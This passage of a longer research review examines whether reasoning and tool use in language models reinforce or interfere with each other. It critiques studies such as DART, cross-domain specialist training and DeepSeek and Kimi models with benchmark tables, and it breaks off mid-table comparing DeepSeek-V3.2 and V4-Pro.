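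The gains from critical training are too small to support a strong conclusion. They amount to 0.8 points in mathematics and 1.9 in science, or about one standard deviation of the original model's scores across three rounds of testing. Those rounds repeated only the test, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. The version with the best reasoning scores was also a fairly poor agent, succeeding at 62% of the household tasks. A version that received imitation and reinforcement learning after critical training reached 96.2%, but the paper's reasoning comparison doesn't include it.

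The same study contains a better-controlled test of whether reasoning helps a model act. The researchers repeated the whole sequence with the same pairs of actions, reward and later stages, but had the model choose between the actions without reasoning first. The two finished models can be compared on familiar and unfamiliar household tasks, a simulated online shop called WebShop, and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments.

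The version that had practised reasoning scored 34.6 out of 100 in ScienceWorld, compared with 28.1 for the other version, and 42.8% in WebShop, compared with 38.5%. The two were within 2 points of each other on the household tasks, and the version without reasoning was slightly ahead on the unfamiliar ones. The versions differed only in whether they had practised reasoning, so the experiment comes close to isolating its effect. It supports the idea that practising reasoning can improve an agent, at least in some environments. However, the agent practised reasoning about its own next move, so the result doesn't show that practising competition mathematics would have the same benefit.

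The model also kept much of its improvement in judgement when it stopped writing out its reasoning. On 400 new pairs of household actions, the original model chose the expert's action 45% of the time. The model with critical training did so 86.5% of the time when it could reason first and 80.8% when it had to choose immediately. Reasoning may therefore matter more while a model learns to act than when it later applies what it learned.

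### Deliberate and reactive tool use

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve problems with a code interpreter and observed two styles. Reactive models thought briefly and called the tool often, while deliberate models thought for longer and made fewer calls. The strongest models were deliberate, and more than 70% of their calls ran successfully, a much higher rate than for reactive models.

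This fits the view that good tool use depends on good reasoning, but it is only a correlation. The researchers classified the models' styles after training rather than assigning them. The models also differed in their starting weights and training recipes. The weakest recipe restricted how far each update could move the model and had no penalty for overlong answers. A better recipe could have produced both more careful thinking and more accurate code, without one causing the other. Researchers could test this by keeping the recipe fixed and requiring different amounts of thought before each tool call.

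More reasoning does not always lead to better tool use. In another of the paper's experiments, Yu and colleagues took Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which Alibaba had already trained to reason at length, and gave it the same reinforcement learning with a code interpreter. The model solved many problems from the start but rarely called the interpreter, and its calls fell towards zero as training went on.

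The reward in these experiments favoured tool use by adding 0.1 for each tool call when the answer was correct. But if the model never calls the interpreter in any of its attempts at a problem, none of them can receive the bonus.

### Reasoning models that ignore their tools

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* reports the same reluctance in reasoning models that had received no further training. The researchers gave three Qwen3 models a Python tool and tested them on BeyondAIME, a set of very hard competition problems. The 30-billion-parameter "thinking" model made almost no calls to it. Its "instruct" counterpart, which Alibaba trained to answer without long reasoning, averaged 1.38 calls per attempt. This suggests that training for long reasoning discourages tool use, though the two models' training may have differed in other ways.

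Simply offering the tool also lowered accuracy. The larger thinking model fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, even though it almost never used Python, and the 4-billion-parameter thinking model fell from 54.3% to 50.3%. The paper treats this drop as a special weakness of thinking models, but in its own results the instruct model fell further, from 51.3% to 39.5%. The thinking models differed from the instruct model in ignoring the tool.

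A model that ignores a tool may still be able to use it. Yu and colleagues note that models trained for long reasoning do call search engines when a question requires knowledge they lack. Such models can often solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, so they may gain little from using a tool. Yu and colleagues' own thinking model began to use the interpreter actively after they fine-tuned it on complete examples of tool use.

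Even then, the thinking model's head start in reasoning didn't last. After reinforcement learning, it performed about as well on the 2025 AIME as a model that had started without the long-reasoning habit. Yu and colleagues suggest that the thinking model had to unlearn some old habits while learning new ones. They conclude that models do better when they learn reasoning and tool use together from the beginning. The similar scores only weakly support that conclusion, but they do count against the simplest version of Altman's claim, in which a strong reasoner should have a clear advantage in becoming an agent. However, the experiment used one small model, and the test was still mathematics, with the interpreter as an aid.

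A model can also learn to call tools before it learns to benefit from them. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter thinking model on tool trajectories, and the model's calls increased quickly while its accuracy fell. Many of the early calls repeated checks or looped without progress. The calls began to produce useful results regularly only later in training, and accuracy then rose. A test of correct function calls would probably detect that the model had learned to call tools but not whether the calls helped, which may partly explain why BFCL scores tend to move so differently from scores on longer tasks.

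### Tool training that weakens reasoning without tools

Tool training can also damage reasoning. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, a 4-billion-parameter thinking model scored 54.3% on BeyondAIME without tools. After fine-tuning on tool trajectories alone, it scored 34.1%, again without tools, and 44% of its attempts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The model had learned to rely on code and continued to do so without an interpreter. It wrote programs in its chain of thought, made up their output, and used that output in the rest of its reasoning.

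Mixing ordinary text-only solutions into the training examples reduced the damage. The score without tools recovered to 49.0%, and the share of unfinished attempts fell to 19%. With Python available, the score barely changed, from 53.5% to 53.0%. Most of the interference therefore came from the choice of examples, and the model could keep nearly all of its reasoning ability while learning to use the tool.

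## Experiments that train both abilities together or apart

Some researchers suspect that reasoning and tool use interfere with each other whenever one set of weights has to learn both, which would be a deeper problem than badly chosen examples. If each ability improved more when trained without the other, joint training would be much weaker evidence against the ladder.

### Six versions of a search agent

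Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, looked for this problem inside single trajectories. They trained models on Search-R1's question-answering task and classified the tokens the model wrote as tool use if they were inside a search query and as reasoning otherwise.

In the policy-gradient formula, setting a multiplier m to 0 excludes text that a tool returned from the update. Li and colleagues also set m to 0 for search queries to train a reasoning specialist that learned only from its thoughts. To train a tool specialist, they set m to 0 for the thoughts instead. The joint model learned from both thoughts and search queries, as in ordinary training. Two hybrids combined different models only at test time.

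| Version | Writes the thoughts | Writes the searches |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Untrained model | Untrained model |
| Reasoning specialist | Model trained on thoughts only | The same model |
| Tool specialist | Model trained on searches only | The same model |
| Joint model | Model trained on both | The same model |
| Reasoning hybrid | Reasoning specialist | Untrained model |
| Tool hybrid | Untrained model | Tool specialist |

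Each version answered each question 50 times. Li and colleagues converted the share of correct answers, p, into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 when p is 50%, about 1.4 when it is 80% and about 2.8 when it is 94%. Their logistic model treats a version's log-odds as a sum of up to six terms: one each for the base model, tool use and reasoning, and one for each pair of these trained together in that version. The six versions give six equations, enough to find all six terms for each question.

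In the term that pairs reasoning with tool use, the hybrids cancel out. Writing L for log-odds, this leaves

interaction = L(joint) − L(reasoning specialist) − L(tool specialist) + L(base).

The interaction is zero if the joint model's gain over the base equals the sum of the two specialists' gains, and negative if it is smaller. Li and colleagues tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on several sets of factual questions and found a negative interaction for most questions. The terms that pair each ability with the base model were mostly positive. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning and tool use compete when they share weights.

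### A negative interaction without a loss

The interaction can be negative even when joint training does no harm. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, each specialist 80% and the joint model 88%. Their log-odds are 0 for the base model, 1.39 for each specialist and 1.99 for the joint model. Adding the specialists' gains predicts log-odds of 2.77, or 94%, so the interaction is 1.99 − 2.77, or −0.78, even though the joint model outperforms both specialists.

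The prediction is also hard to meet. Raising a score from 50% to 80% removes 60% of the errors. If each kind of training did this independently, 16% of the original errors would remain and the joint model would score 92%. Its log-odds would be 2.44 and the interaction −0.33, so the two kinds of training would appear to interfere even though neither changed the share of errors the other removed.

Scores near 100% make the problem worse. A model that was right 50 times out of 50 would have infinite log-odds, so Li and colleagues smooth the counts. If the smoothing adds half a right answer and half a wrong one, a perfect record has log-odds of log(50.5/0.5), or about 4.6, and no model can score higher. Suppose both specialists and the joint model are always right and the base model is right half the time. The interaction is then 4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6 + 0, or −4.6, which looks like severe interference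 even though the joint model is always right. Li and colleagues report that negative interactions cluster on questions with high accuracy, as expected from this effect, and positive ones on questions with low accuracy, where the joint model has more room to improve.

Overlap between the abilities would also make the interaction negative. Suppose the base model fails because it searches for the wrong person. Better reasoning could identify the right one, and a better query might find them anyway. Either specialist would then correct the error, so the prediction counts the correction twice, but the joint model can make it only once. The negative term would come from both abilities correcting the same error, which favours merging the rungs. The interaction term cannot distinguish this from competition. A joint model that did worse than one of its own specialists would be much clearer evidence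 of harm.

The hybrids' scores are easier to interpret. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, the reasoning hybrid with 3 billion weights answered 43.5% correctly, even though an untrained model wrote its searches. The tool hybrid, which combined trained searches with untrained reasoning, answered 24.8% correctly. This gives some support to the idea that acting well depends on reasoning well. But Li and colleagues sorted the tokens in a way that favours this result. The decision to open a search apparently counts as reasoning, as does everything the model writes about the results, so only the wording of the query counts as tool use.

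### Gradients at right angles

To explain the negative interactions, Li and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each question and computed separate gradients for thoughts and searches. Gradients of the same kind from different attempts pointed in similar directions, but the thought and search gradients within one attempt were nearly at right angles. They infer that joint training moves the weights in a compromise direction that suits neither ability.

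However, directions at right angles are independent, not opposed. If u and v are again the updates from the thoughts and the searches, then v·u is zero. A small joint step therefore improves the searches exactly as much as training the searches alone would, and the same holds for the thoughts.

Joint training can still be slower if the training algorithm limits the length of each step. When u and v are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is about 1.41 times as long as either. Shrinking it to the length of one of them leaves each ability with about 71% of the progress it would have made alone. This doesn't limit what the model can eventually learn, but it may matter in this study because the main comparisons ran for only 100 steps.

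Unrelated directions in a very large space are almost always close to right angles. Two random directions among 3 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00002, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A near-right angle between the gradients for thoughts and searches would therefore be weak evidence by itself, but gradients of the same kind did resemble one another, so training on thoughts and training on searches evidently change the weights in different ways. This is modest evidence that the two abilities rely on different parts of the network, though some of the difference could come from format, since a search query is a short string of keywords and a thought is not.

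Gradient angles also predict damage poorly. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning that mixed mathematics, code, chat and instruction following. The gradients of two domains were positively aligned in 9 of 16 controlled trials, yet in some of those 9, one domain was substantially damaged after the next update. Across the trials, alignment at a single point correlated weakly with damage (−0.19). A measure of how far each update reversed the previous one's effect on the model's output had a stronger but still loose correlation with damage (0.40).

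### Separate adapters for thoughts and searches

Li and colleagues also tested a remedy, and that test is stronger evidence than the interaction term. Their method, Disentangled Action-Reasoning Tuning (DART), uses low-rank adaptation, which trains a large model with fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each weight matrix W, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so for an input h the layer computes Wh + BAh instead of Wh. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it holds about 4.2 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 holds about 33,000.

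DART gives the model one adapter for thoughts and another for searches. The software switches to the search adapter when the model writes the marker that opens a search, and switches back when the search ends. No trainable weight receives updates from both thought and search tokens. The table compares DART with Search-R1's usual training, in which thoughts and searches share every weight. Scores are average exact matches over seven question sets, except in the last row, which covers four.

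| Starting model | Shared weights | DART | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.399 | 0.063 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 0.303 | 0.405 | 0.102 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.420 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.350 | 0.416 | 0.066 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.443 | 0.464 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 0.480 | 0.497 | 0.017 |

DART's gain didn't come from adapters themselves or from the extra weights they add, because a single shared adapter of rank 16, the same total size as DART's two, performed about as well as Search-R1. Two entirely separate models, one for thoughts and one for searches, did about as well as DART. When Li and colleagues gave DART and Search-R1 identical search results, DART still answered more questions correctly. DART also found relevant passages more often, so separating the weights seems to have helped both reasoning and tool use.

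However, the advantage shrinks in larger models. On the four sets of questions in the last row, DART's lead was 0.090 for the 3-billion-parameter base model, 0.084 for the 7-billion one and only 0.017 for the 14-billion one, which also belongs to a newer family. We would expect this if small models lack the capacity for both skills, but six comparisons cannot establish a trend. Even the largest of these models is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

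The choice of algorithm can matter more than separating the weights. Li and colleagues use GRPO in all their comparisons. Search-R1, which shares all the weights, had already reached 0.431 with PPO from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, higher than DART's 0.416 from the same starting model on the same seven sets. Interference under GRPO may therefore partly reflect a weakness of the training recipe.

The gain was also smaller when Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to answer questions by querying a database. Over six tests, the matched single adapter averaged 71.6%, while DART and the two separate models both averaged 73.1%. As in the search task, the model could take at most four actions. Neither task resembles several hours of software repair, let alone several days of work.

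DART trains reasoning and tool use jointly, because one reward at the end of each trajectory trains both adapters, but the two adapters do not share weights. Its success is therefore evidence against the idea that reasoning and tool use are one ability with one set of weights, but not evidence that developers should train them at different times.

One of the paper's comparisons even favours training the two abilities together. DART's search adapter had trained alongside a reasoning adapter, and it scored 37.2% on Natural Questions when the untrained model wrote the thoughts. The tool hybrid, whose specialist had trained only on searches, scored 24.8% in the same arrangement. Li and colleagues interpret the gap as damage from joint training that cannot be repaired at test time, even though the lower-scoring specialist had trained on a single ability.

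### Conflict in longer tasks

In *MCPDisCo*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same conflict in tasks with many more tools. They trained Qwen3-4B to use 527 tools for everyday work such as travel planning and office tasks, with up to 20 calls per attempt. They scored thoughts and tool calls separately, then applied the thought reward only to thought tokens and the tool-call reward only to tool-call tokens, instead of applying one combined reward to every token.

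They then added gradient surgery, which changes an update only when the two gradients conflict, meaning they point more than 90 degrees apart. Suppose training on the thoughts gives a step of (1, 0) and training on the tool calls gives a step of (−0.5, 1). The two partly cancel along the first coordinate, and their sum is (0.5, 1). Surgery removes from each step the part that opposes the other, which leaves (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 1), for a sum of (0.8, 1.4). The combined step now goes further in both of the original directions.

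During training, the angle between the gradients stayed around 90 degrees, with occasional periods of conflict. The untrained model completed 15 of 95 test tasks. Training with the combined reward raised this to 23, the full method reached 25, and separate rewards without surgery reached 21. Each method was trained only once, so the two-task gap between the combined reward and the full method is far too small to show that conflict held the model back. Most of the improvement came from joint training, with or without the remedy. Du and colleagues describe the conflict as a way that joint learning can fail, not as an inherent incompatibility.

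The reward for thoughts is also a weak proxy for reasoning, because it measures only how many of the task's keywords appear in the thoughts and how similar neighbouring sentences are. Du and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure checks the logic. Even so, the trained model relied on its thoughts. It completed 16 tasks with reasoning switched off, while the untrained model completed 15 with reasoning and 14 without. Nearly all of what the model had learned about acting therefore depended on thinking first, which is more consistent with Altman's claim that reasoners enable agents than with the view that reasoning and acting are independent skills.

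### Five specialists and what each one learned

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, tested whether practice at mathematics helps or harms an agent, which is a broader question than competition inside a trajectory. They used a design that earlier studies of transfer mostly lacked. They made five copies of the same model, trained each with reinforcement learning in a single domain, and tested every copy in every domain. They did this for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and for Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode switched off.

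The agent specialist was trained on about 10,000 simulated office tasks. The mathematics specialist was trained on about 38,000 hard problems, apparently without tools. Each table cell gives the percentage score of the 4-billion-weight model, then that of the 8-billion-weight model. LiveCodeBench tests competitive programming, and IFBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions about its answer.

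| Trained on | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 | IFBench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 53.1 / 14.6 | 57.2 / 46.0 | 59.6 / 45.9 | 30.3 / 25.9 | 63.9 / 58.6 |
| Mathematics | 58.4 / 39.9 | 61.8 / 52.4 | 60.6 / 46.1 | 30.8 / 26.5 | 63.1 / 58.2 |
| Science | 57.4 / 19.1 | 62.2 / 52.5 | 60.9 / 46.2 | 30.8 / 26.5 | 64.2 / 58.8 |
| Coding | 56.1 / 16.2 | 57.7 / 46.3 | 63.7 / 50.9 | 30.7 / 25.7 | 64.9 / 57.8 |
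| Following instructions | 52.5 / 15.8 | 58.9 / 46.2 | 59.5 / 46.1 | 49.0 / 42.8 | 54.1 / 57.7 |
| Agent tasks | 54.5 / 16.6 | 58.4 / 46.6 | 60.2 / 46.2 | 30.0 / 25.9 | 72.2 / 64.9 |

Training in reasoning barely affected function calling, and vice versa. Mathematics training raised the larger model's AIME 2026 score by 25 points but changed its score on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, by less than half a point. Agent training raised BFCL scores by 8 points in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one. It changed AIME 2026 scores by only 1 to 2 points, which is within the noise for a 30-problem competition. On the previous year's AIME, the smaller model scored slightly lower after agent training than before it.

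Wu and colleagues' results are the cleanest evidence so far that one ability can improve a great deal without the other. They agree with the result for Microsoft's rStar2-Agent, although that model had practised with Python and Wu and colleagues' model had not. Their results therefore show that practice at reasoning alone does little for function calling, but they don't test interleaved thinking, where a model learns to reason with tools.

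Wu and colleagues conclude that mathematics, science and coding reinforce one another. The evidence is clear for mathematics and science, since training on mathematics raised the science score nearly as much as training on science did. It is much weaker for coding. Training on mathematics raised the LiveCodeBench v6 score by a point or less, and training on coding raised the science score by half a point or less. Skills that people usually group together as reasoning can therefore develop fairly separately.

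The largest loss in the table came from training on detailed instruction following, not reasoning. This training lowered the smaller model's function-calling score by almost 10 points, and the loss grew as training went on. A second version, trained with adapters, lost over 11 points, while the larger model lost only 1 to 2. Training can clearly damage tool use, but mathematics training didn't cause the damage in these experiments.

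### Combining the five specialists

Wu and colleagues then compared three ways to produce one model with all five skills: merging the specialists' task vectors, running mixed reinforcement learning on all five domains from the start, and distilling the specialists into a single student. These roughly match K2-Horizon's recipe, DeepSeek-V3.2's final stage and DeepSeek-V4's recipe, respectively.

| Method | AIME 2026 | IFBench | BFCL |
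|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant specialist | 58.4 / 39.9 | 49.0 / 42.8 | 72.2 / 64.9 |
| Merged task vectors | 61.6 / 43.3 | 41.0 / 37.0 | 71.8 / 63.5 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 59.0 / 47.2 | 39.8 / 37.9 | 71.3 / 65.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 57.5 / 41.0 | 47.3 / 42.8 | 72.4 / 62.2 |

All three methods kept most of the specialists' gains in mathematics and function calling. In both models, mixed training beat the mathematics specialist at mathematics, and it either beat the agent specialist or came within a point of it. If reasoning and tool use seriously interfered with each other, these results should have been worse. Merging and mixed training fell short mainly in following instructions, which training in the other domains did little to improve.

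Mixed training also needed surprisingly little agent practice. Agent tasks made up about 12% of the data, so over 800 steps the mixed model trained on roughly 12,000 agent prompts, while the specialist trained on 38,400. The specialist may have stopped learning early, or the other domains may help an agent only after it has had some practice with tools.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a similar study of Qwen3-4B-Base, supports the second possibility. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 50.1% on BFCL. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, science or instruction following alone left the score between 49.6% and 50.6%, while agent training alone raised it to 59.1%. Mixed training raised it to 60.7%, and distillation from all five specialists raised it to 61.4%. Pairing the agent specialist with just the mathematics or coding specialist also scored higher than the agent specialist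 alone. According to the paper, the other domains cannot teach tool use because they involve no tool calls, but what they teach becomes useful once the model can use tools.

That would reconcile much of the conflicting evidence on transfer. Training on mathematics without tools doesn't change function-calling performance, while training on mathematics and tool use together does better than training on tool use alone, but only by about 2 points. The mixed run also lasted 1,000 steps, compared with 400 for the tool-only run, although the proportions in its data imply that it contained fewer than a third as many agent prompts.

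### What the angles between task vectors mean

Wu and colleagues found the same grouping in the weights. They compared the specialists' task vectors in layer 16, near the middle of the network, where training had changed the weights unusually strongly.

| Pair of specialists | Cosine, 4B model | Cosine, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 0.0217 | 0.0507 |
| Mathematics and coding | 0.0103 | 0.0082 |
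| Any pair with agent tasks or instructions | At most 0.0023 in size | At most 0.0023 in size |

The pattern also held in other layers. It suggests that training for mathematics and training for tool use change the weights in largely unrelated ways. Li and colleagues' gradients suggested the same for thoughts and searches.

But all of these angles are very close to 90 degrees. Even the larger model's mathematics and science vectors are about 87 degrees apart, yet mathematics training raised that model's science score by 6 points. Two abilities can therefore help each other considerably while their task vectors look almost independent. The differences between the cosines are somewhat informative, but a near-right angle alone is weak evidence about whether two skills share anything.

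A task vector also records only what training changed, not everything the model uses. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) measured these separately for mathematics, coding, question answering and creative writing. For each domain, it listed the 10% of neurons in each layer that training had changed most and the 10% that were most active when the model worked on that domain. For any two domains, the lists of changed neurons shared less than 19% of their combined neurons. For mathematics and question answering, the lists of active neurons shared about 52%, so the model used many of the same neurons for both skills even though training had mostly changed different ones.

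None of these studies made that comparison for mathematics and agent tasks. Without it, the geometry supports the view that the two require different training, but gives little reason to think that they use different parts of the network.

### Damage from training in sequence

Ding and colleagues also show that abilities with nearly independent gradients can still harm each other. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking in turn on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing. Its mathematics score reached 66.5% after the mathematics stage and fell to 57.7% by the end of training. In a comparison run that mixed the domains, the cosine similarity between the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero because conflicts in some layers cancelled out agreement in others.

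The damage was easy to repair. A short return to mathematics brought the score back to 66.0% and changed the other three domains by less than a point. Undoing 9.8% of the changes from the question-answering stage, with no further training, recovered 57% of the mathematics performance lost in that stage. The quick recovery suggests that the model had not lost the ability itself. The experiment included no agent tasks, so it does not show how agent training affects reasoning. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) does report the problem for agents, saying that training in successive domains eroded earlier gains. The developer therefore mixes reasoning, coding and agent tasks in every stage and raises the share of agent tasks over time.

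Some apparent interference comes from how much training each domain receives. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) distilled specialists in mathematics, coding and following instructions into one student, which at first achieved only 36% of the specialists' gains. Instruction tasks made up 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens the student learned from, because their answers were so short. Rebalancing the domains and refreshing out-of-date reward estimates raised the figure to 83%. Disagreement between the specialists seemed to matter much less. Agent trajectories can be far longer than answers to mathematics problems, so a run that mixes the two could easily undertrain one of them in the same way.

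### Skills that a task needs at the same time

A model that keeps two abilities after joint training may still be poor at using them together. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems and function calls, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which requires a model to combine both skills to repair real software.

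On separate tests of coding and function calling, the distilled student reached 97% of its teacher's average score. On software repair, its score rose only from 6.6% to 8.1%, while the teacher scored 9.8%. A model trained on the same two skills with mixed reinforcement learning scored 7.8%. Wang and colleagues used standard settings with little tuning, and the scores are too low to rank the two methods. Both gains still look small compared with the 25 points that Raoof and colleagues added to a larger model's score by fine-tuning it on complete agent trajectories.

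The comparison is loose because the models and training methods differ, but it suggests that a long repair requires more than the ability to write code and call functions. A model also has to find the fault, keep track of what it has tried and respond to failed tests, and short exercises in either skill give it little practice at these.

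## Released models tested without thinking or without tools

Developers can test a finished model with its thinking switched off, with its earlier thinking deleted, or with no tools. Thinking here means the separate reasoning that a model writes before an answer or a tool call. These tests measure how much a model depends on thinking or tools while it works, but they are much weaker evidence of how it acquired its abilities. For example, a model that can do a task without tools may still have learned to do it with them.

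### DeepSeek-R1 as a reasoner without tools

DeepSeek's R1 is a clear past example of a model that could reason but had little agency. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model cannot use tools such as search engines and calculators. DeepSeek also did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering, because evaluating each attempt took so long that it slowed training. The paper reports that R1 was not a huge improvement on these tasks over DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base.

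| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI's o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 16.0 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 | 717 |
| GPQA-Diamond (%) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 50.8 |

R1 scored twice as high as V3 in competition mathematics but only 7 points higher in software repair. Reasoning may not account for all of those 7 points. R1-Zero scored 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified, only about a point above V3, and R1's later training stages included software engineering data.

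Even the software scores involve little agency. DeepSeek ran the test with Agentless, a framework that takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps, such as locating the fault and proposing a repair, instead of letting it choose its next action.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had the best software score in the comparison but solved only 16% of the AIME problems. Because the software test used a fixed framework, these results show that a model can repair software without being good at competition mathematics, but not that it could pursue a goal by itself. They therefore don't establish that the model is an agent without being a reasoner, the combination that the ladder excludes.

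R1 is a reasoner but not an agent, which puts it at level two of the ladder. DeepSeek treated the missing tool use as unfinished work and said an environment for training it would not be hard to build. Its later models learned to think between tool calls, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 72% and 74% on SWE-bench Verified in several frameworks, including Claude Code, where the model chooses its own commands. V3.2 differed from R1 in many ways, so the gain of more than 20 points has no single cause. But R1's uneven abilities were evidently due in good part to the tasks DeepSeek chose to train it on.

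### Kimi K2 and its thinking successor

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model with nearly the opposite emphasis. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model without extended thinking that is particularly strong in software engineering and agent tasks. According to Willison's *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), both this model and the thinking version that followed about four months later have a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's own *Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that the company built the thinking version from Kimi K2 and trained it to interleave reasoning with tool calls.

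| Test | Kimi K2 (%) | Kimi K2 Thinking (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 49.5 | 94.5 | 45.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 75.1 | 84.5 | 9.4 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 70.3 | 74.3 | 4.0 |

The scores for the thinking model come from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, and Kimi K2's τ²-Bench score comes from *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article on a rival model. The two sources' τ²-Bench results for GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2 agree to within 0.3 points, so the comparison seems fair. However, the article may have used a later update of Kimi K2 than the one tested on the AIME.

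The thinking model nearly doubled Kimi K2's mathematics score but gained only 4 points on the customer-service test τ²-Bench. That test may understate the change because its tasks are fairly short. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. The model scored 60.2% on the web-search test BrowseComp, where people scored 29.2%.

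Kimi K2's place among the four profiles depends on the reasoning test. With a threshold of 60% on the AIME, it would be an agent but not a reasoner, but it outscored R1, the standard example of a reasoner, on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. A model without extended thinking can also write some working in its answer. Kimi K2 is therefore good evidence that a model can act competently without long chains of thought, but not that it can do so without being able to reason.

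### Three thinking modes in DeepSeek-V4

Kimi K2 Thinking had more training than Kimi K2, so the differences between them don't come from thinking alone. DeepSeek-V4 allows a closer comparison because the same weights can run without thinking, with high effort or with maximum effort. The table gives the results that *DeepSeek-V4* reports for V4-Pro, the larger of its two models. HMMT is a mathematics tournament, IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers, and Toolathlon tests long tasks across many everyday software tools.

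| Test | No thinking (%) | High (%) | Maximum (%) | Share of maximum score kept without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 33% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 35.3 | 88.0 | 89.8 | 39% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 | 81% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 91% |
| Toolathlon | 46.3 | 49.0 | 51.8 | 89% |

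Without thinking, the model lost about two-thirds of its score in the mathematics tournament but only about a tenth in software repair. The small drop in software repair suggests that good agents don't always have to write out long reasoning first.

But the test conditions exaggerate the contrast. On the reasoning tests, DeepSeek gave the model a context window of 8,000 tokens without thinking and 384,000 at maximum effort, so without thinking it had little room to work through a hard problem even in its visible answer. In software and terminal tasks, the model could take up to 500 steps within a window of 512,000 tokens.

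Those steps can partly replace a chain of thought. An agent that makes a bad repair can run the tests, read the error and try something else without writing a long plan. A model working on a mathematics problem without tools gets no such feedback, so switching thinking off removes its main chance to find and correct a mistake.

A common problem with these tests is that a model that has always learned to think before acting may fail without thinking simply because it has never worked that way. This is less of a concern for DeepSeek-V4, since DeepSeek trained specialists for each mode with different length limits. But all three modes share one set of weights, so training in the thinking modes may have improved the model's actions when it does not think. Liu and colleagues' household agent likewise kept most of its improved judgement when it had to choose an action immediately.

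### Familiar and unfamiliar tools in DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek-V3.2 depended more heavily on thinking in some agent tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 46.4% with thinking and 37.1% without it in Claude Code, a gap of 9.3 points. DeepSeek also obtained a score of 39.3% without thinking, but in a different framework called Terminus.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* includes the same comparison for other agent tests. In MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, a model operates outside services through a common standard for connecting AI systems to software.

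| Test | No thinking (%) | Thinking (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.1 | 73.1 | 1.0 |
| τ²-Bench | 77.2 | 80.3 | 3.1 |
| MCP-Universe | 38.6 | 45.9 | 7.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, in Claude Code | 37.1 | 46.4 | 9.3 |
| Toolathlon | 25.6 | 35.2 | 9.6 |
| MCP-Mark | 26.5 | 38.0 | 11.5 |

DeepSeek describes the model's performance without thinking as "slightly worse" but still competitive. That fits the software repair results well, but on MCP-Mark the model lost almost a third of its score.

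Practice might explain the difference. DeepSeek had trained the model on about 25,000 software repairs, and thinking added almost nothing on software repair. It had not used the environments and tools of the four tool-use benchmarks in reinforcement learning, and thinking added 7 to 12 points on three of them. Perhaps practice teaches a model to do familiar tasks well without thinking, so thinking helps most on unfamiliar ones. This is only a suggestion, because the tests also differ in difficulty and length.

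DeepSeek recommends non-thinking models for frameworks such as Terminus and Roo Code, which return tool results to the model as user messages. DeepSeek-V3.2 deletes its reasoning whenever it receives a user message, so in these frameworks it would lose its plan after every tool call. DeepSeek repeats the advice for DeepSeek-V4. The advice addresses a compatibility problem and is not evidence that reasoning harms agents, but DeepSeek evidently considers an agent without thinking good enough for practical use.

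### A better agent that is a worse reasoner

DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking is better at reasoning than the newer V4-Pro without thinking, but worse at agentic tasks. This is a double dissociation, meaning that each system is better at one of two abilities.

| Test | V3.2 with thinking (%) | V4-Pro without thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3 | 35.3 |
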